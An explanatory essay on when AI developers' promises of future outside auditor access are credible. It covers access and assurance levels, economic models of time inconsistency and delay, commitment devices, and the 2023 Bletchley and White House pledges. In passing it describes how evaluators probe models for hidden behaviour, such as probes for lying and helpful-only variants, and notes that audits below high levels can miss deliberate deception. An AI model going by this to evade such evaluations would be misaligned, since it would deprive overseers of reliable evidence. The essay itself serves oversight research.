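# Promises of Future Outside Access to AI Systems: When They Can Be Believed

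## What a promise of future access contains

An access pledge is a promise by an AI developer, made in public or in a contract, to let a specified kind of outsider examine its models or records. Developers make such promises because much of the evidence about the safety of their systems never leaves the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this evidence would help criminals and some would help competitors. The public therefore has to rely on people who are allowed to examine it. Often the pledge is for deferred access, which is due on a later date or after some event, and the delay gives the developer time to change its mind.

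In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the pledge is voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit were still incomplete years later.

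The developer in such a pledge trains the model and holds the information outsiders would want to see. An auditor is an outside body that checks the developer's safety claims using information the public does not have. One example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government testing institutes. Both have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

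Developers commonly pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues worry that even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may think the next contract does. A government institute is not paid by the developers it examines, but without a law granting it access, it too needs the developer's permission.

### The parts of a pledge

A promise of future access has five parts: who gets access, what they may see, when, on what condition, and who decides whether the developer has kept the promise.

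The December pledge gives little detail on most of these points. It identifies who would get access only as "an external auditor". The White House wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety" but doesn't list the models, files or people the auditor could access. The date applies only to hiring the auditor.

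The pledge puts no condition on the hiring, which counts in its favour. Many pledges depend instead on an event, such as the next model release or the end of a security review. The date or event that makes access due is the trigger, and it matters a good deal who controls it. If the trigger is the end of the developer's own security review, the developer can delay access by prolonging the review.

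A promise of access can also name who decides whether it has been kept. The six companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of their own boards review compliance in January. Many pledges name no one, which leaves no way to settle a dispute. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the access an employee has. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and presented them as fulfilling its commitments to the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman pledged. He may well be right, but no one is appointed to judge a chief executive's public statement, so readers have to compare the pledge with the agreements themselves.

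### From querying a model to questioning its staff

"Access" can mean very different things, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: access to the model, information about it, and time.

An outsider who gets no access before release can test only the public product, so any danger the tests find is in something people can already buy. The product's safeguards hide what the underlying model could do without them, and query limits may keep the sample too small to prove anything.

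The next step up is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends prompts to an unreleased model and reads its answers but cannot inspect its internals. One weakness is that the evaluator can easily miss rare answers. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Black-box testing is much more informative when evaluators can also see the model's chain of thought or test a "helpful-only" version of the model. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning the model writes before answering, and it helps evaluators tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to. The helpful-only version lacks the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators need this version to find out the worst a model could do if its safeguards failed, because they learn little about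 a model's ability from a refusal.

Grey-box access gives the evaluator partial access to the model's workings. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each successive piece of text. By adding these up, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the evaluator chooses), which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

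White-box access gives evaluators access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and to the internal signals it produces as it runs. Evaluators can then look for hidden behaviour, for instance with probes that detect internal patterns associated with lying. Developers fear theft most with this kind of access, although evaluators can work on the developer's own servers and never hold a copy of the model. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. By November OpenAI had agreed to embed researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, to do something close to this. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

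Even access to a model's weights doesn't show an auditor how the company behaves. An auditor also needs training records, logs of how the company used its computing power, minutes of the decision to release, and conversations with the people involved. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, and talk to staff directly. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October it began giving a METR team this kind of access.

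Permission to see information is separate from permission to publish it. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask for confidential material to be removed from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

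The time evaluators get also matters, because even extensive documents are of little use to someone who has no time to read them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run their existing tests and find the obvious problems, but cannot build new tests or rerun the ones that broke.

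The same code asks for "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means in practice, and Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to fill the gap:

- AL1 is black-box access, including the chain of thought and the helpful-only version, with basic information and at least 20 working days. It supports basic assurance only, since the evaluator will probably find just the obvious weaknesses.
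- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. The evaluator can now aim tests at particular dangers, repeat them until the statistics are sound and put real pressure on the safeguards.
- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and more than 20 working days. The evaluator can probe the limits of what the model can do and check the developer's published results against the originals.

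They think AL2 is within developers' reach today.

The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues count access to the chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues, in a glossary from the same month, count it as grey-box, even though Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both papers. A developer that pledges "grey-box access" without listing what it includes leaves itself room to choose what to provide.

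### How much an audit can establish

Access Levels describe what the developer provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much to trust the auditor's conclusion and cover the whole company as well as the model.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor can conclude | What can still slip past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Standard tests turned up no glaring problem in this system | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
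| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up on a rerun, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
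| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by separate teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it wants to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet |

The most important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Below AAL-3, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that is lying to them. At AAL-1, they largely take the company's statements at face value. White-box access alone does not solve this problem, because an auditor could spend two months examining one model's weights and never learn of a second model that the company did not mention.

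Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought each might be achievable in 2027 if serious investment began soon. So a developer that pledges a full external audit without naming a level could mean anything from a three-week exercise to an audit that nobody yet knows how to do.

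### Three tests

Knowing what a pledge contains does not settle whether to believe it. Three tests help with that.

A pledge is binding if the developer would lose something it badly wants to keep by breaking it, or if somebody else can force the developer to perform. It is monitorable if outsiders can verify for themselves whether the developer is providing access at the promised depth. It is resistant to postponement if the trigger is a date or an event outside the developer's control, and if a default rule takes effect when the deadline passes without action.

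A pledge can pass one test and fail the others. A contract with heavy penalties that grants access "at a mutually convenient time" is binding, but the company can still delay access for years. The December pledge does best on monitoring, since a company can name its auditor and the auditor can confirm it. The pledge is voluntary, so it is weakly binding. It protects against postponement only until the company hires an auditor.

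### Five ways a pledge fails

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, promises in March that an auditor may examine the weights of its next model for thirty days before release.

The most obvious way to break the promise is to refuse access. The model is ready and the auditor calls, but Larkfield replies that circumstances have changed and it won't let anyone in. Everyone can see the refusal, so it hurts the company. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt the standard response from financial auditing, which is to draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, and to report accordingly.

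Larkfield can avoid that consequence by reinterpreting the promise. It announces that its new system is an update to the old model, so the "next model" has not arrived and the promise is not yet due. It can plausibly say this if nobody defined "next model" in March.

Larkfield can delay the visit without disputing the promise. It says the visit will begin as soon as the secure room is ready, but the room isn't ready until a week after the release. The delay is hard to object to because, until the release, there is no particular day on which Larkfield has broken its word.

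A diluted promise can look like one that was kept. The auditor arrives on time and stays for thirty days, but works through a query interface while Larkfield's engineers answer written questions about the weights. Larkfield then reports that the audit took place, and only someone who knows what the auditor saw can tell that the access was AL1 instead of the promised AL3.

Lastly, a third party can obstruct a developer that is willing to keep its promise. Larkfield grants access, but a government department bars two of the auditor's staff from seeing the weights because they are foreign nationals. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information and that privacy law restricts access to some datasets. Larkfield could have reduced this risk in March by applying for the permits or by naming a substitute auditor who would not need them.

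## Why a promise of later access is hard to believe

Larkfield may sincerely promise access in March and still have good reason to break that promise when the auditor arrives. Making the promise can immediately win goodwill from customers or persuade a government to hold off on regulating. By the time Larkfield has to keep it, the company has already benefited from that goodwill, and letting the auditor in means delaying the launch by thirty days and risking that outsiders learn its trade secrets. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best option when the planner makes it but no longer the best when the planner has to carry it out.

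Outsiders therefore need a reason to think Larkfield will follow through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe the actor will do what it has bound itself to do.

### A good plan that goes bad

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account of time inconsistency in government policy. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once the houses are up, the government's best choice is to protect them, so they build there, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Patents have the same structure. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage inventions, but once an invention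 exists, the efficient choice is to let everybody copy it.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the policymaker's choice in each period is the best one available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later choices will be made the same way. They use a two-period example to show that such a policy can fall short of the best overall plan. What people do in the first period depends partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period, the first is over, so a government choosing the best policy from then on ignores the effect of that expectation. The best overall plan has to include it. The missing term is the effect of later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on the final result, and the consistent policy is best only if this term is zero. For an access pledge it can hardly be zero, since the developer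 makes the pledge to change what outsiders do now.

Even a far-sighted board at Larkfield would have trouble making a believable promise of later access. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the whole future at every step and still ends up with a worse result, because nothing makes a later policymaker care about expectations people formed earlier. The theory leaves out honesty, and some executives will keep a promise simply because they made it. But outsiders can't easily tell which executives those are, and the ones who made the promise may have left by the time access is due.

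### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose that being believed in March is worth 150 to Larkfield, and that giving access in the autumn will cost it 100. If it breaks the promise, it may get caught and pay a penalty, and it will lose some of its reputation. Keeping the promise pays when

C ≤ p × F + R

where C is the cost of giving access, p the chance that somebody detects the breach, F the penalty if they do, and R the value of the lost reputation. R has no probability attached because people grow suspicious without proof: if no audit report ever appears, they draw their own conclusions. (If the breach is so quiet that nobody even wonders, R has to be multiplied by p as well.)

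Suppose the chance of detection is 0.3, the penalty is 200 and the reputation is worth 20. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 200 + 20 = 80, which is less than the 100 it costs to keep it. Larkfield therefore breaks the promise and gains 150 − 80 = 70, compared with 50 if it had kept its word. But outsiders can make the same calculation. If they expect a breach, they withhold the goodwill and Larkfield gets nothing, whereas an enforceable promise would have left it 50 better off. A penalty of 300 would have been enough to make Larkfield keep the promise (0.3 × 300 + 20 = 110), and so would a 0.5 chance of detection (0.5 × 200 + 20 = 120). A developer that intends to keep its promise therefore has a selfish reason to want a penalty for breaking it.

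The condition also suggests that a calculating developer that breaks its promise will more often dilute the access than refuse it outright. Refusal, where p is 1, costs Larkfield 220, while dilution, where p is only 0.3, costs it 80.

C is the least certain number here, because Larkfield doesn't know in March what access will cost in the autumn. If a competitor is about to launch a rival model, a thirty-day wait might cost 300, and a penalty that looked ample in March would then be too small to make Larkfield keep its promise. Pledges are most likely to fail when developers are competing most closely, which is probably when outsiders most want to examine their systems.

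*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a very similar condition for a state that has agreed not to arm but is tempted to do so secretly. Other states find out if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon is then visible, or if monitors notice the attempt before it succeeds. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success in a given period, and monitors have a 30% chance of noticing an unsuccessful attempt, the chance of punishment is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%. The state complies if the reward it would forfeit, multiplied by the chance of punishment, is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating.

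### When putting it off looks harmless

Larkfield could pass this test and still never let anyone in, because it might postpone access by a month, every month, without ever deciding to break the promise.

Akerlof, in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), showed how small losses from repeated delay can add up to a large one. In his account, a cost today seems larger than the same cost tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), expressed this as a formula in which a person counts present costs in full and multiplies all future costs by a fraction, here 0.8.

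Suppose giving access costs Larkfield 100 whenever it happens, and each month's delay adds a further cost D, perhaps from a fine or more bad press. If Larkfield waits a month, the total cost is 100 + D, but from today it feels like 0.8 × (100 + D). If D is 25, waiting feels like 0.8 × 125 = 100, the same as acting now. If D is 20, waiting feels like 96, so Larkfield waits. It faces the same choice the next month and waits again. After ten months, the delay has cost it 200, and it still faces the original cost of 100.

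Larkfield can go on like this only if it believes each time that it will act next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who believe this naive, and contrast them with "sophisticated" people who have the same bias but know it. Their example is a report that someone must write on one of the next four Saturdays, missing that day's film. The films get better each week, and the losses from missing them are 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person with no bias writes the report on the first Saturday. With future losses weighted at one half, the naive person compares 3 today with half of 5 and goes to the cinema. They do the same on the second and third Saturdays, and end up missing the best film. The sophisticated person puts the report off only once. On the second Saturday, they foresee that they would put it off again on the third and miss the last film. Half of 13 is more than 5, so they write the report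 that day.

The same foresight would nearly solve Larkfield's problem. If it knew its own habits, it would accept one month's delay, which feels like 96, but not two, which feel like 0.8 × 140 = 112. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that if no single cost or reward can exceed some ceiling, a naive person, who lacks this foresight, can lose as much as twice that ceiling however small the bias is. A sophisticated person, who has it, loses less and less as the bias shrinks towards zero, and the loss shrinks towards zero too.

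In their model, the report must be written by the last Saturday, but a promise of access "once our security review is complete" has no deadline.

The theory is about individuals, and the 0.8 is an assumption, not a measurement of any developer. It may not apply to a company, which has lawyers and schedules to keep track of its commitments. But individuals run companies, and the manager who has to interrupt this month's launch may not be the one who pays next year's fine. O'Donoghue and Rabin also doubt that experience reliably corrects the problem. They point out that people know they are generally too optimistic about finishing projects, yet remain too optimistic about the current one.

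The delay condition also shows how large a penalty needs to be. A fine of 20 a month would be paid every month without ending the delay, but one that starts at 10 and rises past 25 would force a decision. In *Incentives for procrastinators* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin study the harder case in which the burden of the task varies from day to day and only the person doing it knows how large it is. Some waiting is then sensible, and the person setting the penalties can't tell it from procrastination. They find that the best available penalties typically increase over time.

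### Waiting for the rules to change

Some delay involves no bias. Bisin and Hyndman (2019) observe that waiting can be the best strategy when the burden of a task changes over time. A developer that owes a government access might reasonably hope that the next government will drop the demand, that a court will strike down the law behind it, or that in a year the model will be too outdated for anyone to want access.

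Suppose Larkfield has no bias, so it counts future costs in full, and the obligation has a 10% chance of disappearing each month. Waiting a month costs D for certain, plus a 90% chance of still having to pay the 100. The expected cost is D + 90, so waiting is better whenever D is below 10. The calculation is the same the following month, so Larkfield will keep waiting until the obligation disappears or the numbers change. If Larkfield has both motives, the 0.8 weighting and the 10% hope, it will accept delay costs of up to 35 a month, since 0.8 × (35 + 90) = 100.

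A developer that is procrastinating looks the same from outside as one that is waiting for political change, because both say they will provide access "soon". The procrastinator wants to provide it in the long run and may even welcome a deadline, but a developer that is waiting for an election will resist a deadline or ask for one just after the vote. It will give in only if delaying would hurt it more than it expects to gain by waiting, or if the obligation would survive the change it is hoping for.

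### Ways to bind the promisor

Most of the remedies work by changing one of the numbers above, but a developer may decline them for innocent reasons. Laibson (2015) notes that few people choose to bind themselves in advance or will pay much to do so, even when they are prone to delay. In his model, the burden of doing the task changes every period, and someone who doesn't know how large it will be has reason to keep some flexibility. A developer's refusal to post a bond is therefore only weak evidence that it means to cheat.

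The most drastic remedy is to remove the option of breaking the promise. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in his work on American threats and alliances in the Cold War. The political scientist Reiter lists some of the methods that Schelling and others described, including binding alliance treaties and computers with the power to start a war. A developer could do something similar by giving a custodian a copy of its model, with instructions to open it to the auditor on a fixed date, or by using hardware that enforces the commitment. These methods are much better at securing access to files than cooperation from staff, since no device can make an engineer answer questions frankly.

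Making a promise irrevocable is also dangerous. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made the threat of retaliation believable but left little chance of stopping a mistake. The stakes are lower for an access pledge, but a custodian who must open the files on 1 October will do so even if thieves broke into the auditor's network the day before.

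A hostage or a bond leaves the developer free to break its promise but makes it lose something if it does. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes such commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. The burden of proof can matter more than the size of the bond. In the example above, Larkfield gained 20 more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. If it forfeits the bond only when someone proves a breach, and the chance of that is 0.3, the bond has to be about 67 to make up the difference. If it forfeits the bond unless the auditor certifies that access took place, 20 is enough.

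However, whoever holds the bond may be tempted to keep it, so the developer has to trust the holder as well as the auditor. A sum large enough to deter a start-up from breaking its promise may also be too small to matter to a company worth a trillion dollars. If the developer forfeits the bond only for refusing access, it can still delay without penalty, unless it loses part of the bond for each month of delay.

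*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they are serious. They can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs, by paying for something expensive such as mobilising troops. A public pledge changes the keep-or-break condition because it raises R. A purely sunk cost does not affect the condition. If Larkfield spends 50 on a conference about openness, that may show that it cares about its image, but the 50 is gone whether or not it lets the auditor in.

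Leaders don't bluff in Fearon's model. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, replied that mobilising troops both costs money and improves the odds of winning a war, and that bluffing becomes possible again once a model allows for this. Similarly, Larkfield pays for a secure room for auditors in advance, and the room makes the eventual visit cheaper. The room is a better sign than the conference that Larkfield will keep its promise, though Larkfield could build it and never let auditors in.

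There is some evidence that commitments hold when breaking them is damaging. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimates, from disputes between 1993 and 2007, that making it more politically damaging to back down leads a country to stand firm more often in 78% of the country pairs studied. But those were threats between states, made in view of voters or rivals at home. A developer's customers may not know that it made a pledge, in which case R is close to zero.

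Another remedy is to give the decision to somebody who doesn't share the temptation. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government promises stable prices and people set wages accordingly, but a little surprise inflation would then reduce unemployment. People expect this, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. One response is an independent central bank, whose officials have discretion but don't have to win elections. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made a similar argument about seventeenth-century England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Kings had often failed to repay their loans on time. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans by itself, and lenders became willing to lend it far more.

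Parliament was a good guardian partly because many of its members had property to protect. A committee of the developer's directors has less reason to insist on access, because directors answer to the shareholders who would bear the cost. A delegate is useful only if it has the power to grant access and is hard to dismiss.

Finally, a developer that expects to deal with the same people repeatedly may keep its promises to secure future deals. Suppose Larkfield gains 20 a year from being trusted, starting next year, and would lose all of it by breaking its word. If it values each year at half the one before, those gains are worth 20 today, the figure used for R above. If it values each year at nine-tenths of the one before, they are worth 180, and Larkfield keeps the promise even without a penalty. So much depends on how patient the developer is. Developers who think the next two years will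 decide who wins in AI have little reason to protect their reputation for the ten years after that.

Reputation also depends on somebody noticing a broken promise. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists accurate monitoring and patience as requirements for a reputation mechanism. Reputation also works better when the injured parties act together. Economic historians have argued that medieval rulers encouraged merchant guilds for this reason. A ruler who robbed a single trader lost only that trader's business, but a guild could keep all the traders away, so merchants felt safe enough to come. Similarly, if only one auditor stops working with a developer, the developer can easily replace it.

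### What an inspection gives away

So far C has been a fixed number, but it depends on how much the auditor gets to see. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible. They prove that without this trade-off, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

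Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have let the inspectors in and the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion relies heavily on a counterfactual, but the misreading of Iraq's obstruction is well documented. The case is a reason not to automatically treat a developer's refusal as a sign of guilt, but if auditors simply excused refusals, every developer would cite security.

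Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Checking limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

Better design can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets is called managed access.

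Weights are harder to handle this way than missiles. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is worst when the thing to be inspected sits next to other secrets, and a model's weights are both what the auditor needs to examine and the company's most valuable secret. Schlegel and Sun connect the problem to a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but inspecting it already gives the buyer the information. Similarly, an auditor who has learned how one developer trains its models will still know it when visiting the next developer.

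Access deep enough to reassure people may cost Larkfield 100, while breaking its promise would cost only 80 in penalties and lost reputation. Under the keep-or-break condition, it would then break the promise, though it would willingly give shallower access that costs 40. If so, developers will tend to keep the promises that give outsiders the least information.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the promisor has complied. This works if both sides trust the third party. A private auditor may also work for the developer's competitors. A government institute avoids that problem, but it belongs to a state that can regulate the developer or take its technology. *Commitment, Coercion and Markets* argues that markets depend on institutions that stop those with coercive power from abusing other people's property rights. A developer may also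 want a believable promise from the inspector before granting access.

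## The 2023 Bletchley agreement and other early pledges by AI companies

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models for safety work (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). In July the White House obtained broader promises from seven American companies. The most disputed pledge came in November, when Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

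### What Sunak announced and what the participants published

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, delivered on the last day of the summit, Sunak (2023) complained that only the companies making new AI models were testing them for safety. He said governments and companies had now reached "a landmark agreement" to test models together before release, and he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

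The session produced a much vaguer text. In the chair's statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), ten named companies and company divisions, ten countries and the European Union "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after deployment. But no company promises to hand over a model, and the statement includes no deadline or description of the access. Its most definite task is for AISI, which had to build its testing process in time for the models due in 2024.

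The statement doesn't settle which government should do the testing. One sentence gives governments a role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", so an American company could treat the US government as its only examiner. Another preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where people merely use the models, which means Britain could also ask to test them.

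The UK government (2023) also issued a press release in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the new institute, though neither promised it access to a model. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in the summit negotiations, answered that question six days later before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He told the MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. (The published list has ten names because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately.) Asked whether the developers had agreed to full access, he referred the MPs to the statement and said that in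 it the companies "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing", but the statement contains no such sentence. He acknowledged that the agreement had no legal force and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Clifford also said the government wanted to be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. AISI would test a chatbot if that was what the public would use, but if the developer planned to let customers fine-tune or download the model, AISI would need to do the same. It was not asking for full access to the weights. For a chatbot, this is less than the AL1 access described earlier, because the public version has its safeguards switched on. Even so, AISI was still negotiating contracts with the three companies that had promised access in June. Clifford called the contracts "very complex documents" because the companies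 had trade secrets to protect. The testers also had secrets, and had obtained terms that kept their questions out of the training of later models.

Ministers continued to describe the agreement in the strongest terms. A statement to the House of Commons on 9 November, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), claims "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models". In December Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow such testing. Earlier in the hearing, she had said that the government planned no AI law in that session of Parliament because legislation takes about a year in Britain and the next models were due within six months. She presented the Bletchley agreement as part of what Britain was doing in the meantime. The government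 also worried about stifling innovation and might not have legislated anyway, but the companies had already benefited somewhat from a promise they had not yet had to keep.

### The first models arrive

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies it had looked at had not given AISI access to their models before release. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), which summarises Politico's article, only Google DeepMind had done so, with its Gemini model. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to any unreleased model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, noted in its newsletter that Anthropic had just released Claude 3 without giving AISI time to test it. The newsletter called Claude 3 the most powerful model then available to the public.

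The newsletter also reports the companies' reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should only have to comply with American rules. Others at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow releases.

Meta's objection has some support in the Bletchley text, which refers to models "developed within their countries". Google DeepMind, the one company that had reportedly given access, has its headquarters in London. Duplicate testing is also a real problem, since a developer that owes separate tests to a dozen governments could spend months on them. But Britain and the United States had agreed that same month to work together on testing, which should have reduced the duplication.

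The worry about secrets is weaker for the access AISI wanted. Competitors can question a chatbot freely once it is on sale, so a few weeks of early questioning by a government mainly reveals the product's timing and abilities. Secrecy would be a much better reason to refuse access to weights, which AISI had not requested.

Delay was probably the most serious obstacle, and Clifford had anticipated it. He told the MPs that OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4, mostly by itself, and that this had been possible only because it had no significant competitor at the time. He said the commercial pressure to release the next version early would be very large. In the previous section's terms, C, the cost of giving access, had risen since the companies last did this kind of testing.

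In May 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Fourth progress report* that it had tested one advanced model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on such testing. It named neither the model nor the companies. Testing one model is consistent with what Politico reported, because AISI would have tested only one if a single company had given it access. "Engagement" could mean a completed test or a meeting about a contract.

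Donelan did not name the models when MPs questioned her in the Commons in April. In its report at the end of May, the parliamentary committee asked the government to list the models that AISI had tested before release and those it had been unable to get, and to name any developer that had refused. The committee wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. It still had to call the agreement "reported" six months later, although its members had questioned both Clifford and Donelan about it.

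A new government replied in January 2025, fourteen months after Sunak announced the agreement. According to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, work was continuing on securing access agreements with developers for testing before and after deployment.

### Whether there was a promise to break

Some observers doubt that the companies ever made the promise they are accused of breaking. In the comments on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, one reader suspected that Politico had got the story wrong. Another reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and violated its spirit, though they had broken no specific written commitment. His main argument was that the companies did not dispute the agreement when journalists asked them about it. A sceptic replied that there may have been nothing beyond the session at Bletchley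 and its statement. The newsletter then revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

The companies' silence doesn't prove much, because a developer negotiating a contract with AISI has little to gain from publicly contradicting the prime minister. Clifford's testimony is better evidence, since he had worked on the summit, was leaving his post that week and volunteered that the companies could withdraw. But Sunak's government had strong reasons to describe a vague understanding as a landmark agreement, and the document Clifford cited does not contain what he said it did. The companies probably did give some kind of assurance at the summit, but the two sides may have understood its scope differently.

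The case of Claude 3 shows why a breach is impossible to prove. A critic would have to show that Claude 3 belonged to the "next generation", that Anthropic made its promise to Britain as well as to the United States, and that holding talks with AISI did not count as collaborating on testing. None of these points is clear from the published text. Anthropic may have broken its promise, or it may have kept one that was much smaller than Sunak made it sound.

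The missing text also hurts a developer that keeps its promise. Google DeepMind reportedly gave access, but it could not point to a term that it had fulfilled and its competitors had not. If nobody can tell which companies kept the promise, keeping it does little for a company's reputation. All of them then have a lower R, the reputation a company would lose by breaking its promise.

### Scoring the White House commitments

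The text of the White House commitments of July 2023 is public, so researchers could check whether companies kept them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the first of the eight commitments, companies promise internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Others cover sharing information with governments, protecting model weights and publishing reports on what models can do.

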